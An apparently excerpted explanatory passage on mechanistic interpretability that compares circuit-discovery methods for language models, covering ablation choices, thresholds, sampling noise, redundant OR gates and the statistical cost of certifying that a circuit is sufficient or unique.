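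The two interventions sometimes give similar results. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing one group of neurons on Yavuz's two-step questions lowered the margin by 1.31 times its original size, and replacing their values with those from another question lowered it by 1.37 times.

For IOI, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* compares two versions of ACDC with the same threshold:

| Replacement value | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every run | Accuracy |
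|---|---|---|---|
| From a second prompt | 353 | 174 | 90.8% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 87.5% |

The edges found in every run make up 49% of the average circuit in the first version but only 14% in the second. The larger size of the second version's circuits doesn't explain the drop, because larger circuits would overlap more by chance. More likely, when the edges outside a circuit are set to zero, the circuit has to supply constant signals as well as information about the names, and many different edges may be able to supply the constants. If so, part of the variety of circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* comes from zero ablation and has little to do with how the model identifies the right name.

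Both interventions are valid. Zeroing a signal tests whether the model depends on it at all, and swapping tests whether the signal carries the information that differs between two prompts. Swapping is more relevant to a claim that a circuit identifies a name or draws an inference.

### Where to set the threshold

The required success rate changes the size of a circuit even when everything else stays the same. He and colleagues also swapped heads in seven models fine-tuned to follow instructions. When the task was recalling a country's capital, one head in Qwen2.5-1.5B could transfer the answer from one prompt to another more than half the time, but exceeding 90% took two heads. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same thresholds required two and three heads.

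The results also depend on how a test defines success. The Edge Pruning circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* agreed much more when they had to match the full model's probabilities than when they only had to get the answer right.

Low overlap between two circuits is evidence that a model has more than one circuit for a task only if both can perform the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared equal-sized circuits found by ACDC and by a refined version of edge attribution patching. In the models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while the other method's circuits recovered 2% to 15%. Differences between the two methods' circuits are therefore weak evidence about how many circuits these models have.

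### Which prompts the search uses

Every search uses a sample of prompts, so a different sample may produce a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues examined this in a second 2025 paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found that gradient-based attribution scores vary greatly between inputs and that the circuits are sensitive to the search settings.

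Even modest noise can make circuits look very different. Suppose 100 edges clearly matter, another 1,000 matter equally little, and a search keeps the top 300. It will always keep the 100 important edges and fill the other 200 places almost at random. Two searches would agree on all 100 important edges but share only about 140 edges in total, a Jaccard overlap of 0.30.

Changing the type of prompt can reduce the overlap by a similar amount. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared the top 5% of edges in GPT-2 for several versions of IOI. The average overlap was 0.57 between versions that differed in syntax and 0.54 between those that differed in complexity, but only 0.30 between those from different domains. To attribute such a difference to the prompts, we need to know how much two samples of the same version would differ.

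*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping only the edges found in most runs. In the invented example, each run has a 20% chance of keeping any given unimportant edge. After ten runs, only about six of the 1,000 unimportant edges would have appeared in more than half, while all 100 important edges would remain. This method filters out noise well, but it can also discard edges that the model uses redundantly.

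### AND, OR and adder gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that redundancy is a major reason searches return different circuits. They describe three ways components $A_1$ and $A_2$ can feed a later component $B$. In an AND gate, $B$ works only if both inputs are present. In an OR gate, either input is enough. In an adder gate, each input contributes part of the effect.

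Researchers can test an edge in two directions. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one signal with its value on an altered prompt. Denoising starts from a run on the altered prompt and restores one signal to its normal value. The table shows what happens when researchers test $A_1$ alone.

| Gate | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND | $B$ stops working, which reveals $A_1$ | $B$ still lacks $A_2$, so the test misses $A_1$ |
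| OR | $A_2$ keeps $B$ working, so the test misses $A_1$ | $B$ starts working, which reveals $A_1$ |
| Adder | $B$ gets weaker, which reveals $A_1$ | $B$ partly recovers, which reveals $A_1$ |

Most search methods rely on noising, so they have trouble with OR gates. Edge attribution patching scores each edge with the others intact, so it misses both inputs. ACDC can delete $A_1$ without loss, but then it has to keep $A_2$. If it tests them in the opposite order, it keeps $A_1$ instead. This may be one reason its circuits for IOI depend on the order in which it tests heads.

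Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that, in circuits made of these gates, a smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of the AND and adder gates but only one edge from each OR gate. If the OR gates have $n_1, n_2, \dots, n_m$ inputs, the number of such circuits is therefore

$$n_1 \times n_2 \times \cdots \times n_m$$

Ten OR gates with two inputs each would give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally small circuits in a model whose wiring never changes. If we also require that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour as fully as possible, the circuit has to include every edge of every OR gate, so only one circuit meets both requirements.

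Their proposed method runs a noising search and a denoising search and compares the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to adders. The two searches need matching cut-offs, or some adder edges end up in the wrong class. In their experiments, OR gates usually joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the task needs.

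The scheme doesn't cover every kind of redundancy. In the module described earlier, any three of six neurons are enough. Noising one neuron has no effect because five remain, and denoising one has no effect because it restores only one of the three required. One could describe the module as 20 AND gates that feed an OR gate, but the network contains no components that correspond to those gates.

The rule of keeping only edges found in most runs can also break circuits that contain OR gates. If an OR gate has three interchangeable inputs and each run keeps one at random, each input appears in about a third of the runs. The rule would usually discard all three, and the remaining circuit wouldn't work.

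### What a finite experiment can establish

Even after researchers settle on a test, they can run it on only some of the possible prompts. He et al. worked out which claims about circuits an experiment on a limited set of prompts can establish, and how many interventions each claim needs.

A common practice is to measure several candidate circuits on a batch of prompts and report any that exceed the threshold. People who do this often report circuits whose true success rate is just below the threshold. For example, a set of heads with a true success rate of 89.5% has about a 39% chance of scoring above 90% on 100 prompts. In GPT-2 models, He and colleagues found that this practice led to accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

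They propose certificates instead, which limit the chance of ever asserting a false claim to a chosen level, such as 5%. A certificate works somewhat like a bet. Suppose the claim is that a set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time. The stake starts at 1, is multiplied by 1.056 after each success, and is halved after each failure. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the stake stays the same on average, since $0.9 \times 1.056 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 1$. At lower rates, it shrinks on average. So if the true rate is 90% or lower, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the experiment runs, which makes reaching 20 good evidence that the true rate is above 90%.

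The claim "some set of at most $k$ heads suffices" needs only one such set, which He and colleagues call a witness. Their certificate divides the initial stake among the candidates, so a single successful candidate can establish the claim. Near the threshold, the average number of interventions needed is at least about

$$N \approx \frac{2\tau(1-\tau)\,\ln(1/\alpha)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the required success rate, $\Delta$ is how far the best set exceeds it, and $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of a false claim. This is an inverse-square law, so halving the gap quadruples the cost. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a gap of five percentage points requires at least about 220 interventions, and a gap of half a point requires about 22,000.

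The actual number of interventions was several times higher but followed the same pattern. The median was 391 for one Stanford model, whose best pair of heads succeeds 97.5% of the time, and 93,916 for OpenAI's GPT-2 small, whose best set of three heads succeeds 90.5% of the time. In 3,600 audits of false claims in the GPT-2 models, none of the claims was certified.

He and colleagues also tested their method on the seven instruction-tuned models, which have up to 7.6 billion parameters, using IOI, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. They searched for promising sets of heads, recorded their claims and how many interventions they expected to need, and then drew new prompts to certify the claims. They certified 220 of 223 claims with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and 89% of the intervention counts fell within the predicted range. They didn't have to list every possible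 set in advance. The number of interventions depends on how early the search proposes a good candidate, not on how many sets of heads exist.

Showing that no smaller set suffices takes more interventions because it requires evidence against every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took roughly 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took between 110,000 and 330,000. He and colleagues could therefore certify the exact size of the smallest sufficient set in only six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For IOI in the largest model, they could establish only that this set has between two and seven heads. That model has 784 heads and therefore 306,936 pairs, more than they attempted to test.

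### The cost of certifying a unique circuit

Showing that only one set of heads suffices requires one certificate that the set works and others that rule out every rival. Certifying the circuit's size isn't enough. For capital cities in Qwen2.5-1.5B, He and colleagues certified that some pair of heads is sufficient and that no single head is, but other pairs might work equally well.

The GPT-2 results come closer to showing a unique circuit. He and colleagues tested every pair of heads, as well as all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in each model. In all six models, the smallest sufficient set was unique among these subsets. This result is exact, but it covers only those subsets, the 2,048 prompt pairs they used, and swaps at the last token.

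This kind of check takes many more interventions in larger models. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336 heads and therefore 56,280 pairs. Ruling out a pair that never works takes two interventions, so ruling out every rival pair would take at least 112,000. The same model has 6.3 million sets of three heads, which would take at least 12.5 million interventions. Ruling out even one close rival, a pair that succeeds 89.5% of the time, takes at least about 22,000 interventions, and no number of interventions can reliably separate a pair at exactly 90% from one just above it. Researchers should therefore fix the threshold in advance, since moving it slightly could turn one sufficient pair into two.

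Larger circuits have too many rivals to test one at a time. GPT-2 small has about $3 \times 10^{28}$ sets of 26 heads, the size of the published IOI circuit, and about $10^{42}$ sets of 11 edges. To prove that such a circuit is unique, researchers would need to rule out many rivals at once. For example, if they could show that the effects of edges add up, they could calculate the effect of any set from the effects of its individual edges.

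Showing that a circuit isn't unique can take much less work than showing that it is. If two sets of components both pass the test and have no components in common, each contains at least one minimal circuit, and those circuits must be different. Researchers then need to find only two such sets and don't have to rule out other circuits. Yavuz's disjoint groups of neurons meet this condition when the test is whether a group can change an answer, but not when the test is whether it can produce one.

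The 20 IOI circuits don't meet this criterion, because they all contain the same 11 edges. Those 11 edges alone pass at a threshold of 90% accuracy, so all 20 circuits could contain the same minimal circuit. At a higher threshold, the shared edges might not be enough, and the circuits could contain different minimal circuits. Researchers could test this by pruning each of the 20 circuits at several fixed thresholds until removing any other edge would make it fail, then comparing the results.
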